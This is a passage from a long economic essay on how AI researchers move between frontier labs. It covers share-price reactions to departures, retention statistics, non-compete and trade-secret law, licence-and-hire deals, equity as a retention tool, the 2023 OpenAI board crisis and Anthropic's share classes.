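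Shazeer's move was public before the weekend, so investors probably had at least a few hours of trading to react to it. Morningstar's *Alphabet* puts the decline over the whole week at a little more than 5%, about the same as Monday's fall alone. Either investors cared much more about Jumper than about Shazeer, the co-leader of Gemini, or the second departure made the first look like part of a pattern, or something else lowered the share price on Monday.

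Even a perfect estimate of the departures' effect on Alphabet's share price would not measure what the two researchers produced, because the price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years. Suppose investors believe that being the leading AI lab would be worth $4 trillion to Alphabet, and the departures lower their estimate of its chances of leading from 30% to 28%. Alphabet should then lose $80 billion in value, even though its models are unchanged and it will most likely be no worse off.

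Investors may also have cared less about losing Shazeer than about why he left. He knew things outsiders didn't about how Gemini's next versions were coming along. If somebody in that position prefers to work for OpenAI, Google may be doing worse than it appears, and its shares should fall even if it can replace him immediately. A scientist's sudden death reveals nothing about the employer's prospects, which is the main reason to trust studies of such deaths over the stock market as a guide to what stars contribute.

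Professional investors disagreed about what the news meant. Morningstar kept its estimate of Alphabet's fair value at $433 a share, about 20% above that Monday's price, and called the fall a buying opportunity.

Four months later, more ordinary bad news had a much larger effect on Alphabet's shares. They fell 13% on 29 October, their worst drop on record, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Alphabet had just reported that searches in its AI Mode brought in less revenue than traditional ones, according to Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026).

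### Institutions or individuals

In a *Nature* essay, Sanders and Schneier argue that companies are paying for a legend, the "10x engineer" who supposedly achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations had more impact than smaller ones. The best-known papers of highly cited scientists also tend to have many authors, and Nobel laureates have published with steadily larger teams. Sanders and Schneier conclude that money is better spent on building strong institutions, which make individuals more productive and outlast them.

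The evidence on team size doesn't show that individual stars are unimportant. Leading scientists find it easier to attract large teams, so large teams could do better partly because stars lead them. A project may also need a hundred people and still fail without a particular one. Studies of scientists who died suddenly test the importance of individuals directly. The dead scientists' collaborators kept their own jobs and other colleagues, but they became permanently less productive. Their productivity fell by 5% to 8%, which is much less than the reputation of star scientists would suggest.

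The evidence better supports Sanders and Schneier's claim that stars depend on institutions. The records of Wall Street analysts who changed firms showed that employers affected their performance, although 85% of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street thought the employer made no difference. But stars who joined stronger firms kept up their performance. Having a good institution is therefore a reason to hire stars as well as an alternative to relying on them.

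AlphaFold, which the essay credits to DeepMind as an institution, may soon provide a better test. Jumper, who co-led that work, is now at Anthropic, perhaps with two of his collaborators on it. If DeepMind keeps producing science of that quality and Anthropic doesn't start to, Sanders and Schneier will have a good case. The opposite result would suggest that the ability belonged to a small team and left with it.

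They are also writing mainly for universities, whose aims differ from a frontier lab's. A lab can benefit from hiring a rival's star even if science as a whole gains nothing. It may also be in a hurry. Building an institution takes years, but a company that is behind this year can at least try to catch up by hiring.

Groysberg and colleagues recommend that companies develop their own stars and work hard to keep them. DeepSeek has done something similar by promoting people quickly. A lab that follows this advice avoids the drop in performance that comes when a star changes employers. But competitors will want to hire its proven researchers, who may leave even after a long tenure, as Jumper did after nearly nine years at DeepMind.

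## How researchers and their knowledge move between labs

Famous departures such as Jumper's are a poor guide to how often researchers change labs. The newest broad figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about two such people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

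In an earlier analysis, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to count how many people had completed two years at a company, among everyone it had hired at least two years before.

| Company | Staff who stayed two years (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
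| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

In one column, DeepMind looks about as good as Anthropic at keeping people, and in the other it looks far worse. The columns cover different years, and DeepMind's retention may have worsened in between. But the number of hires per departure also depends on how fast a company is growing. A lab with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 in a year makes 2 hires per departure if it grows by 10% that year, and 16 if it grows by 150%.

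Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. At those rates, the 2025 ratios imply that Anthropic's departures that year were equal to about 7% of its staff at the start of the year, and OpenAI's to about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic seems to lose a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI.

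Neither dataset isolates top researchers. SignalFire's retention rates cover all employees, and Zeki leaves out managers and executives, who include many of the most influential people. Anthropic's 80% retention rate is also based on a small group, because the company was still tiny at the start of 2023.

### The 11-to-1 ratio

The best-known figure about these moves is that DeepMind engineers are nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. It comes from the same May 2025 SignalFire report, which used data from 2023 and 2024. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) repeated the figure in June 2026.

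SignalFire did not publish the counts behind the figure, and described it both as a likelihood and as a ratio of moves, which can be very different. Suppose DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic. If 11 engineers moved to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, a DeepMind engineer would be only 2.2 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. Anthropic was so small that few people can have moved from it to DeepMind, so a few extra moves could have changed the ratio a lot. SignalFire (2026) published a new report the following June without updating the ratio or the retention rates.

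Zeki's data suggest that Anthropic still attracts DeepMind's staff. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan gives no figures for moves in the other direction, so these numbers can't replace the old ratio.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems overall, although Nolan calls the change a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, but two people joined for every one who left, so 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and 200 arrivals about 31. The AlphaFold 2 paper, published in 2021, named 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 of them had left. Losing 13 people over five years works out to about 11% a year, the same rate as Anthropic's much-praised 80% retention over two years. The loss is more worrying if most of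 them left recently. Love and colleagues report that key members of the team left in the months before June 2026, although some of them only moved to Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company.

Most hires don't come from a direct rival. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the companies the labs recruit from. Google and Meta topped the list for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by companies such as Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the other's list.

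### Whether a firm's place in the network matters

A company's success may depend on where it hires from as well as how many people it hires. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, using about 535 million employment records. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They counted how many people left such jobs at one listed company for another between 2010 and 2022, treating the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia as separate markets.

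They scored each company with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages:

*Score = (1 − α)/N + α × the sum, over all other companies, of (that company's score × the share of its AI leavers who join this one)*

N is the number of companies and α is 0.85. If a fifth of the AI staff who leave a company with a score of 0.10 go to a rival, they add 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.017 to the rival's score. A high score therefore means that a company attracts people from companies that are also good at attracting people.

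Li and colleagues compared each company with itself in different years, holding constant its assets, its cash and its numbers of AI and other employees. A rise of one standard deviation in the (logarithmic) score went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, including its debts. The same rise went with only 1.3% more operating profit, a link that could easily be chance (p = 0.078). Position therefore helps predict how investors value a company, even after accounting for the size of its AI workforce, but it hardly predicts what the company earns. With the other factors held constant, having twice as many AI employees went with an enterprise value about 3.5% lower.

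Li and colleagues also followed companies that had risen sharply in the ranking and matched each with a similar company that had not. The risers' value grew by about 10% relative to their matches. But the risers also hired more AI staff afterwards, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rank from the effect of a larger AI staff. When the researchers used three matches per company instead of one, the results suggested that values may have started to diverge before the rise (p = 0.074). They accept that good business prospects might attract both investors and AI workers.

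None of this is direct evidence about frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the study because they were private companies, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies, so the study's "AI talent" is a much wider group than top researchers.

The top tenth of companies received 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010, but companies at the top did not reliably stay there. In the United States, an average of 73% of the most central companies in the network of AI workers kept their position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network of other workers. Some of this difference may be noise, since fewer people move between AI jobs and a handful of hires can change a company's rank.

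*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tried to measure the knowledge that moves with people by estimating how much more productive American companies became when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent for traditional IT, after accounting for the size of the workforce. It came from hiring people from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. If the same is true of frontier labs, a rival would learn more from someone who had worked across a small lab than from someone with a narrow job in a large one.

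### Non-competes

The law affects how quickly a researcher can take that knowledge to a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce employee non-competes since the nineteenth century, so a researcher there can leave one lab and start at another within days.

In 1999, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, which made it harder for engineers there to move and spread what they knew. California and Massachusetts differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In 2009, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found a better test. Michigan had banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Inventors in Michigan then changed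 employers less often than inventors in states that still had a ban. The drop was largest for inventors who had skills specific to their firm or to a narrow technical field, as many top AI researchers do.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban almost all non-competes nationwide. Its rule would have cancelled 30 million existing contracts, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that a Texas court held the rule unlawful in August 2024. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and it now challenges non-competes case by case. The rule's defeat made little difference to labs in California, but researchers in states that enforce non-competes lost the prospect of a general right to leave for a competitor.

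The law matters most for DeepMind, whose leadership is in London. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect an employer's legitimate interests, such as confidential information. Non-competes have no maximum length, and the employer doesn't have to pay the person during one. Employers can also put people on garden leave, paying them through a long notice period while keeping them away from work. Love and colleagues report that AI researchers in Britain often have lengthy non-competes. Jumper announced his move in June 2026 but was unlikely to start at Anthropic until 2027.

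Such a delay lowers a researcher's bargaining power even if the researcher never leaves. In the earlier example, the researcher's work is worth $50 million a year to the lab, a rival offers $20 million a year, and a replacement would be worth $10 million a year. An unpaid year out reduces the rival's offer to an average of $15 million a year over four years. Splitting the surplus evenly then gives the researcher $27.5 million a year instead of $30 million. The rival may also offer less, because the researcher's knowledge will be a year out of date.

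Britain may soon restrict non-competes. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to do so on 9 October 2026, and Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* says the promise followed complaints from start-up founders. Burnham called the plan a "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", referring to the 1995 court decision that let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee once their contracts ended, as Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) explains. The November Budget didn't settle whether the government wants a ban, a time limit or a salary threshold, but more detail is expected in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

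The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) favours banning non-competes below a certain salary and limiting their length above it. Top researchers would almost certainly earn too much to benefit from the ban, so only the limit would matter to them. The previous government proposed a limit of three months, which would let people move while their knowledge was still fresh. Employers in Mishcon de Reya's survey preferred six or twelve months, which might change little for someone like Jumper. Any limit would also have less effect if employers could lengthen garden leave in response.

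### Trade secrets

A Californian lab can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but it can sue over trade secrets the researcher takes. The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In comments reproduced by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the litigator Sarah Tishler says a company has to show that its rival received and used its secrets. Showing that the rival recruited aggressively or that a new employee downloaded files isn't enough.

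Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, failed this test twice in a case against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it didn't point to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left to join it around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June, Lin dismissed an amended version without allowing another attempt. She reasoned that asking new employees to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

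xAI had more success against an individual engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying files before leaving for OpenAI. In September 2025 Lin temporarily barred Li from any work on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that the files were gone, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. While it lasted, the order worked much like a non-compete, in a state that doesn't enforce them.

Apple's case against OpenAI is stronger. In a complaint filed in July 2026, Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, of using confidential Apple codenames in recruitment and telling candidates to bring hardware parts to interviews (Fortune, 2026). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people is legal in California, but that OpenAI would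 have a problem if it used documents they had taken.

OpenAI denies the allegations. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI must also copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence. OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return about a former employee who went back to Apple.

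That dispute is about consumer devices, where a secret may be a drawing or a piece of metal. An AI researcher's most useful secret might be that a certain training method stops working on large models. The law can protect that too, but the researcher can remember it without copying a file, and the old lab will struggle to prove that a rival used it. Lin's decisions don't bind other courts, but they suggest that labs can legally learn a lot from the people they hire.

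### What a researcher can take

Leaving aside theft, some of what makes a researcher productive moves easily and some can't move at all:

| | Does it go with the researcher? | How long is it useful to a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of expensive experiments | yes, as far as the person remembers them | often months |
| Judgement about what to try next | yes | probably years |
| Contacts | yes, and former colleagues may follow | years |
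| Code, data and documents | not legally | until the rival builds its own |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | not legally | until better models appear |
| Computing power | no | |

Before Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, he had been working on a new Transformer-based design that was giving promising results, a source told Love and colleagues. Shortly before he announced the move, Google reassigned computing power from one of his projects to a team in London. He can't take Google's code or chips, but he knows which of his ideas looked promising, and OpenAI may give him the computing power to test new ones.

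Moves like this matter more when labs publish less, because rivals that can't read about a method have more reason to hire somebody who knows it. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo for some generative AI papers so that competitors wouldn't benefit from them. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's record on hiring and keeping staff worsened around the same time. If the restrictions pushed researchers out, those departures may have spread some of the knowledge that the restrictions were meant to protect. But DeepMind was also turning from open-ended science towards products, and former staff give that as a reason for leaving.

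### How much copying helps

Epoch AI also considers gossip between researchers and reconstruction from public information as ways methods spread. Just learning that something is possible helps a lab, because it can then put serious effort into it without worrying about a dead end. This helped the imitators of AlphaFold 2 and o1.

The movement of researchers and knowledge between labs doesn't let a poor lab catch up with a rich one. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a new model might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Useful ideas also move from poor labs to rich ones. If the same method makes two labs three times as efficient, a lab with ten times the computing power keeps its ten-fold advantage.

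A lab can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone, by training on the model's answers. Epoch AI thinks this technique, often called distillation, could make up for a severalfold difference in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

Researchers who change labs should therefore narrow gaps most between labs with similar amounts of computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic can run experiments on the same scale, a researcher who moves from one to the other could bring valuable knowledge of which experiments the old lab has tried. MiniMax would also learn something by hiring that researcher, but it might not have enough computing power to act on it.

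### Labs founded by leavers

Researchers can also use what they know to raise money from investors and start a rival lab. Anthropic's founders did this after leaving OpenAI, and their company has since become the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

Many researchers have also left DeepMind to start companies. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in 2024. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Hurd says researchers who set up companies often bring friends with them.

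Anthropic is the only one of these companies to have become a frontier lab. Most of the others are too young to call failures, but they have to compete with much richer institutions. Silver's $1.1 billion is about 0.6% of the $175–185 billion that, according to Li and colleagues, Alphabet planned to spend on capital investment in 2026. These start-ups still improve the bargaining position of researchers who stay, because a well-known researcher can now threaten to leave even if no existing lab is hiring.

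### Why mobility helps researchers more than labs

If researchers can move freely, each one has more bargaining power, but their lab's advantage doesn't last as long. Both can be true because a lab's power over outsiders is different from its researchers' power over the lab.

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that is worth $10 million a month until a rival has it. If rivals would need 12 months to discover it themselves, the method is worth $120 million to the lab, but only $40 million if a researcher takes it to a rival after four months. If only one researcher knows the method, the lab should be willing to pay up to $80 million to keep that person for the other eight months.

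If ten researchers know a secret method, the lab has to keep all ten to protect it. It could pay each of them $8 million to stay and still lose the secret if one resigned. When enough people know the method, it makes more sense for the lab to accept a short lead and spend the money on finding the next method.

A secret gives a researcher much bargaining power only while few others know it. Good judgement is a more durable source of power, because a rival can't get it by hiring someone else from the same project. The lab also benefits from that judgement only while the researcher stays. Investors and governments that value a lab for its people have to consider that some of those people may work for a competitor next year.

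Researchers who leave a lab can't take its computing power with them. A lab with a lot of computing power can recover from a departure by hiring someone else who wants to use it, and can quickly put a rival's leaked idea to work. The free movement of researchers and ideas is harder on a lab whose main advantage is its team.

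## What researchers can demand from employers and investors

AI researchers made their largest threat to resign at OpenAI in November 2023. It is the usual example of researchers' power over a lab, and Brookings cites it.

### The OpenAI crisis of 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned the same day. The board had a duty to the non-profit's mission and didn't answer to shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

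By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, with jobs for any colleagues who followed. OpenAI's staff then published a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the whole board resigned and the two men returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

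Microsoft's offer changed what each side would lose if negotiations failed. Without it, people who resigned would probably have scattered among several employers and lost the colleagues and software they relied on. Microsoft could hire them all together. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres OpenAI used, so the group could have kept much of what made it productive. The offer also made mass resignations worse for the board. A board worried about the direction of AI might have accepted a smaller, slower OpenAI, but it had less reason to accept the same people doing the same work at Microsoft, where it would have no say.

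Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we can't tell how many signatories meant it. A pending deal would have let employees sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and anyone who left for Microsoft risked losing their proceeds. But the deal also gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, because it was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms, pressed for Altman's return for the same reason as the staff, and did so while the staff were signing their letter. The crisis therefore shows that staff and investors together can defeat a board that has no money of its own, but not that staff could win against investors. It also doesn't show how much power top researchers had on their own, since people in every kind of job signed the letter.

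The staff didn't get everything they asked for either. Adam D'Angelo, one of the old directors, stayed on the board, and Altman didn't return to it until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat.

### Promises of computing power

Axios reports that, besides pay, top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These are harder to secure than pay, because a contract can fix a salary but a lab reallocates its chips whenever its priorities change.

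In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of very capable AI, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike's ability to get a job at another frontier lab had not been enough to make OpenAI keep its promise.

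Anthropic has refused some demands for money too. When Meta was making very large offers in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wouldn't match them, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. He thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person.

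There is also a practical reason for this policy. If a lab gives one researcher an extra $10 million a year to match an offer, and 100 similar colleagues then ask for the same, keeping one person could cost $1 billion a year. Staff have less reason to seek outside offers if they know the lab never matches them. But this only works if most people stay anyway. Anthropic's staff had a financial reason to stay, because their shares were about to become far more valuable.

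### What investors accept

Famous researchers have won unusual terms from investors when starting their own labs. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, or $1.6 billion for each of its about 20 employees.

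Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product. Its investors also gave up most of their say in how the company was run. Murati's vote on the board reportedly counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares, and the other founders had agreed to let Murati cast those votes.

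These investors were taking less risk than the valuations suggest. On ordinary venture capital terms, investors can choose to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything from a sale. If Thinking Machines had sold for $3 billion on such terms, the investors who put in $2 billion could have taken back the full amount instead of the $500 million their one-sixth stake would have been worth. The $12 billion valuation mainly determined how the owners would divide the proceeds if the company did well.

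A shareholder without votes can't replace a founder who makes bad decisions or refuses a good offer. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever wanted to keep going, and Meta hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. Shareholders got nothing for their shares from that hire, though a takeover would have paid them all.

### When founders leave

Murati's voting rights protected her from investors but didn't stop her co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng, the fourth to leave, said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, according to Axios. Her new job at OpenAI was reportedly to work on AI that improves AI.

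Founders' shares usually vest, meaning that founders earn them by staying, which partly compensates investors when one leaves. Suppose a founder has been promised 5% of a company over four years and leaves after one. The company takes back 3.75%, and everyone else's share grows. The other shareholders break even if the departure lowers the company's value by 3.75%. If four founders leave on the same terms, the company takes back 15%, and the others break even if its value falls by 15%. Investors who paid mostly for the team would expect a much larger fall.

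Start-ups with a working product have customers and revenue to fall back on when founders leave. Thinking Machines had released its first product, a service for customising AI models, only days before Tulloch left. The law firm Goodwin says in *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025) that investors are rewriting their terms and rethinking start-up governance because of sudden departures.

### Licence-and-hire deals

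A large company can hire a start-up's researchers without buying the start-up by making a licence-and-hire deal. It pays for a licence to the technology, usually a non-exclusive one, and the founders and a chosen group of staff resign and join the large company. The start-up then passes most of the fee on to its investors and other shareholders. It still owns its product but has lost the people who built it.

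Google made two of the best-known deals. The figures come from press reports at the time, and neither company published its full terms:

| | Character.AI (August 2024) | Windsurf (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Business | chatbots that play characters | a coding assistant |
| Google paid | about $2.7 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| Who joined Google | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 staff |
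| What investors got | about 2.5 times the 2023 share price | about half of the money |
| Who stayed | about 100 people | about 250 people |
| What happened next | the company relied more on other developers' models | another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

Investors did well in both deals, even though they could do little to stop the founders from leaving. In California, founders can resign and join Google the next week. If a start-up is worth $1 billion with its founders and $100 million without them, investors who bargained alone might accept anything above $100 million. They may get far more because the founders own shares too. Shazeer reportedly made several hundred million dollars from his stake in Character.AI, so he too gained from a high price. A licence also protects the buyer from a lawsuit over trade secrets, and founders who may want to raise money again have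 a reason to treat their investors well.

Competition between buyers can also raise the price. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and Google made its deal when OpenAI's period of exclusive talks ended.

The staff who stayed had the weakest position. Character.AI's employees received money for their shares, but at Windsurf about half of Google's payment reportedly went to the people Google was hiring, and many of their colleagues initially expected to get nothing. Cognition then promised that every remaining employee would benefit financially from its purchase of Windsurf, and it let them keep shares they hadn't yet earned. The Windsurf deal is good evidence that a few people can profit greatly from being scarce, though mostly at their colleagues' expense.

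These deals also let buyers avoid the usual merger review. American companies must notify the authorities before buying large amounts of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers normally fall outside that rule. The US Justice Department was reportedly examining the Character.AI deal by May 2025, and in January 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his agency would look at such deals too.

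Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, had already gone further in a similar case. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its staff. That September the CMA decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so hiring them could count as a merger, but it approved the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. If other authorities adopted this reasoning and blocked some deals, researchers could still resign and move one by one, but they would find it harder to move as a team and still get a good price for their shares. Their outside option would therefore be worth less.

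The buyer doesn't get a lasting hold on the people either, as Shazeer's later move to OpenAI showed.

### Equity as a tie

Shares are a lab's main protection against such departures. Most of Anthropic's stock awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic's share price rose enormously, which increased the amount employees would lose by leaving early.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, is not a researcher, but the company had to publish his terms, which appear in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When Rao joined in 2024, he received options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025 he still had about 8.2 million unvested options, which were worth $667 million at Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share. A rival who wanted to hire Rao in December 2025 would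 have had to persuade him to give up those options, although neither side knew then how high the price would go.

Across the company, options outstanding at the end of June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about $48 billion of that had not vested, according to figures from IBTimes UK. This comes to roughly $9 million for each person employed in September. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks private companies' shares, thinks the prospect of this money kept people at Anthropic. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports him saying that they knew what leaving would cost them.

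This makes Anthropic's high retention hard to interpret. Amodei attributed his staff's refusal of Meta's offers to the company's mission, but staying was also very profitable for them. One of Amodei's own share awards, which Anthropic valued at $9.3 million in June 2025, was worth about $143 million at the offering price.

The tie is strongest for people who joined early, and they aren't necessarily the hardest to replace. Benson pointed out that a junior employee who arrived in 2023 or 2024 would probably do better than a senior one who arrived at the start of 2026. A star researcher hired in 2026 may therefore have less to lose by leaving than an office manager hired in 2024.

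Until a company goes public, it also largely decides when staff can sell their shares. In its 2025 buyback, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A much larger sale in April 2026 paid holders about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share. Such sales are partly a concession to staff, who might otherwise leave for an employer that pays in cash. They also make leaving easier, because someone with $2 million in cash can afford to quit.

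Companies can use equity as a threat, too. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in May 2024 after the terms became public. This is a clearer example than the 2023 crisis of staff winning a concession from an employer, though the bad publicity helped.

Equity also changes what staff want, because a researcher with $20 million in shares loses money if the company slows down, postpones a product or frightens its investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at what he considered a reckless race, gave up shares there that had not fully vested. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he still held shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of the same recklessness, and called them "blood money". He later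 promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. His case shows that equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving, but few people who disagree with their employer also have shares in its main rival to rely on if they quit.

Labs know that large fortunes attract people who mainly want money. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Amodei has worried about this, according to Axios, and that Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is reasonable, but candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants.

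### Who controls Anthropic

The documents for Anthropic's share offering give the best public account of what investors will accept from a frontier lab. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five kinds of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | public investors and others | one per share |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | only on certain matters |
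| F | a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | mainly strategic business partners | none, unless the law requires it |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | elects most of the board |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Four of the seven, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, are best known for their research. In principle, these four could outvote all the other shareholders of a company worth more than a trillion dollars on most shareholder votes, though they couldn't choose most of the board.

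Being an important early researcher wasn't enough to get a share of this power. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and often appears in lists of its co-founders, but he is not one of the seven founders who will control the company. Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

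Other employees have a smaller formal role. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that employees and founders can together overrule the trust, and that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they pledge to charity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, which Anthropic matches three to one, while later recruits can pledge a quarter and get a one-to-one match. Even a top researcher who joined in 2026 will therefore have few votes at first, because hardly any of their shares will have vested.

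Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company raised $81 billion at a price above its planned range and received orders for several times as many shares as it was selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. But investors have also accepted founder control at companies such as Meta and SpaceX, where researchers are less central. They may tolerate it at any company that grows fast enough, so their demand for Anthropic's shares is weak evidence that they made concessions because talent is scarce.

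According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic's prospectus presents its intact founding team as an advantage that is unusual in the industry, and warns that departures of senior staff could damage the company's culture. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. These warnings mean little by themselves, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages.

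### Computing power and the large investors

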